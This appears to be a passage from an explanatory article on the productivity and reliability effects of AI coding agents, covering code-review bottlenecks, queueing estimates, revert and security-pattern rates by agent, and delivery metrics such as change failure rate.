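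In the August version, the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes also rose, from 13% to about 25%. Engineers opened more pull requests too, so the number needing correction more than doubled. These figures don't measure how many corrections each pull request needed.

### What happens when reviewers have no time left

*Queue & AI* (2026) describes how faster coding can move the bottleneck to review. For example, a hypothetical team writes 100 pull requests a week. Reviewers send back 13 and review those again, for a total of 113 reviews, which is all they have time for. Agents then raise the number of pull requests by 23%.

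| | Before agents | More pull requests, same quality | More pull requests, more corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written per week | 100 | 123 | 123 |
| Share needing a second review | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| Reviews available | 113 | 113 | 113 |
| Finished per week | 113 / 1.13 = 100 | 113 / 1.13 = 100 | 113 / 1.25 = 90 |
| Weekly growth of the queue | 0 | 23 | 33 |

If the drafts are as good as before, the team finishes the same amount of work and the queue grows. If more drafts need correction, the team finishes less than it did without agents, even though a manager who counts pull requests would see a 23% improvement.

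Firms can respond by having more people review code. Pipeline Mag reports that the share of workers who review code rose 14% after adoption. If the hypothetical team completed 14% more reviews as a result, it would finish 103 pull requests a week, a gain of 3%.

Waiting times can rise steeply even before reviewers run out of time. Suppose one reviewer can handle 20 pull requests a week, and both the arrivals and the length of reviews vary at random. A standard queueing formula gives the average time from request to finished review as 1 / (20 − weekly arrivals) weeks. If arrivals rise from 16 to 19 a week, the reviewer finishes 19% more work, but authors' average wait rises from a quarter of a week to a full week. This may be why the November version found increases in both finished work and review time.

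Adding reviewers is also harder than adding agents. In the November data, 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code. AI reviewers could do some of the work, but in the August data they wrote only 23.3% of comments, even though nearly 80% of firms had used them. In the survey that Kerner reports, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery.

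### Poorer drafts, stricter rules or bigger tasks

Pull requests in the August data did not become significantly larger, so their size does not explain why reviewers sent more of them back. Pipeline Mag concludes that agents' drafts need more repair. This is plausible, but the study does not measure draft quality directly, and reviewers who distrust agents' code might ask for more changes even if its quality is the same.

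Stricter approval rules could have a similar effect. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton about working at a company that began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and they looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week. A rule like this makes changes wait longer for approval even if the drafts are no worse than before.

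This was one of 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how common such rules are. Waiting for a reviewer also can't explain the whole delay. In the November version, the wait grew by 59.9%, but the time from the start of a review to approval also grew, by 58.5%. A better test would look at pull requests that people wrote without agents. If reviewers at the same firms began sending more of those back too, standards probably became stricter.

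The revision found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching the extra faults. The result would also fit if serious faults were no more common in agents' drafts than in earlier ones and reviewers mostly asked for style changes. The study has no data on production incidents, which would be a better guide to serious faults.

Another possibility is that issues became larger, so that a similar number contained more work. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time did not change. Larger issues are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the check may miss work that nobody recorded in the issue. Jellyfish suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on more testing, more thorough reviews or repairs to old code. Such work could be useful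 without increasing the number of resolved issues.

Finally, firms chose when to adopt agents. The comparison removes lasting differences between firms, such as one always having been faster, but it cannot separate the effect of agents from that of other changes made at the same time. For example, a new head of engineering might buy agents and tighten reviews in the same month. All the firms also pay for engineering analytics, so they may be better organized than most.

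### Other estimates of finished work

Jellyfish itself has published a much more favorable result from similar data. In *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?*, Arcolano grouped more than 700 companies by the share of their engineers who regularly used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Companies with at least 75% regular users completed 56% more epics per engineer than those with fewer than 25%. The typical epic had six tasks in every group, so the difference did not come from splitting work into smaller epics.

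However, this compares different companies over the same three months. Companies that were already fast may have adopted AI sooner. Chen and Stratton compare each firm with its own past, so their estimate deserves more weight.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Demirer, Musolff and Yang matched AI usage records with the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Together, AI tools up to and including autonomous agents increased commits (saved sets of edits) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. Pipeline Mag gives the figures as 240%, 80% and 30%, perhaps from a later version of the paper with more developers.

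Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and zero would mean that they are useful only in fixed proportions. With a standard formula and, for illustration, equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

output = (½ × AI<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × human<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

AI effort and human effort both start at 1, so output starts at 1. If AI effort rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to 1.24. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output only to 1.26, because human effort, the other half of the formula, would still limit it. The real weights may differ, and the elasticity may rise as agents take over more of the work people do now.

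CircleCI's data also show a gap between activity and delivery. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that total CI activity across thousands of teams rose 59%, while main-branch activity fell 7% for the median team. A few very productive teams could account for much of the 59% rise.

A randomized trial avoids the problem of firms choosing their own tools. Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* describes one that METR ran in early 2025, in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The tools were much weaker then, and METR's later estimates could not reliably establish the current effect.

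### Reverts and security in public repositories

Private company data rarely show who or what wrote a change. Some agents label their pull requests on GitHub, so researchers can follow these changes after the merge. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. People wrote 4,027 of them, and five agents wrote the rest. The merge rates below are calculated from Kraishan's counts.

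| Author | Share merged | Reverted within 90 days of merging |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Cognition's Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. The ranking is a poor guide to the products of late 2026, because all of these agents now run on much better models.

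The revert rates are uncertain even for 2025. Kraishan looked for commits that mentioned a revert and touched the file that the pull request had changed most. Some of these commits may have undone a different change to the same file, which might explain why the human rate is almost seven times Vercel's usual 1.7%.

The comparison with people is also only loosely matched. The human changes came from 810 repositories, but only 9,750 of the agents' 33,596 pull requests came from those repositories. The revert figure for Codex covers 17,756 changes, so at least 8,006 of them came from other repositories. Quieter projects or easier tasks could account for part of Codex's advantage. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents do better on simple, low-risk work such as documentation.

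To assess security, Kraishan searched the added code for risky patterns, such as passwords written directly into it. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so there was more code in which a pattern could appear. Per line, the differences between agents and people were negligible. A text search can't show whether an attacker could exploit a pattern, and it misses faults that arise from how parts of a program interact.

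*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) is less reassuring about maintenance. Agents raised monthly commits by 36% in public repositories where they were the first AI tool. Commits barely changed where developers already used AI editors. Code complexity rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%. Complex code is harder to change later, and that difficulty might not appear within Kraishan's 90-day window.

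Duma and colleagues found that human review of agents' work in public repositories was often thin. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did reviews in repositories with no agent activity, so agents may not have caused the decline. The developers also wrote pull request descriptions that were 77% longer and did slightly more testing.

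At the companies in Chen and Stratton's study, by contrast, reviews became slower and had more comments. A company has to run the code it merges and answer to its customers, and it can assign staff to review, while a volunteer project may have nobody available. So findings about review in public repositories may not apply to companies, or vice versa.

### Measuring trustworthy delivery

Lines of code and pull requests measure how much an agent produces. Both can rise when the agent writes verbose code, splits a change into smaller pieces or introduces bugs that require further changes. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and reported bugs rose 9%.

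Merge rate depends partly on when a tool opens a pull request, although it seems closer to quality because somebody accepted the work. A tool that opens one only after its user has approved the code will have a higher merge rate than a tool that opens one before it starts work. In Kraishan's data, people's merge rate was 17 percentage points above Claude Code's, but the revert rates of the two were about the same. A team can also raise its merge rate by reviewing less carefully.

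Rejections can be just as hard to interpret. In the earlier study of agents' rejected bug fixes, failing builds explained only a few of the rejections. A team would learn more by recording the reason for each rejection than by tracking the overall rate.

DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, popularized measures of what happens to a change after the merge. They include change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a failure needing prompt repair, and recovery time, how long the repair takes. A team can also measure later rework and whether users got what they needed.

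| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Change failure rate | Faults that reach users | Many harmless releases can lower it |
| Recovery time | How long users live with a fault | It leaves out faults that nobody notices |
| Later rework | Code that did not last | Normal development can look like repair |
| Completed user needs | Whether the software is useful | A closed task may have asked for the wrong thing |

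Suppose 30 of a team's 1,000 releases fail, for a change failure rate of 3%. With agents, the team makes another 1,000 small releases, and 10 of them fail. The rate falls to 2%, but users now experience 40 failures instead of 30. Honeycomb's total incidents also rose much faster than its incidents per pull request. A team should track total failures as well as the rate.

The amount of rework a study finds also depends on how researchers calculate it. Kraishan divided the number of later commits to a file by the size of the original change. By that measure, Claude Code's changes needed far less follow-up than people's, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines compared with 5.3. But the measure favors larger changes, since three later commits come to 0.6 per 100 lines for a 495-line change and 5.8 for a 52-line one. Most of Claude Code's apparent advantage could come from the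 size of its changes, as its raw count of later commits was only negligibly lower than people's.

DORA's 2025 study found that AI adoption was associated with faster but less stable delivery, according to *Beyond Code Generation*. The Faros data showed no measurable improvement in either speed or change failure rate at the organization level. Both sets of findings are from 2025, before the best current agents were available, and neither proves that AI caused the result. Still, a team that measured only speed would have missed the lower stability that DORA found.

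Whether users' needs were met is the hardest outcome to measure. In the library example, Jira would have recorded the reservation feature as resolved, even though it sent a borrower to the wrong town. Demirer and colleagues came closer to measuring what users gain by looking at four large app marketplaces, where they found a moderate rise in the number of new apps but no increase in total usage. Total usage can stay flat even when a new app does the same job better, so a company would also need to ask its users whether the software solved their problem.
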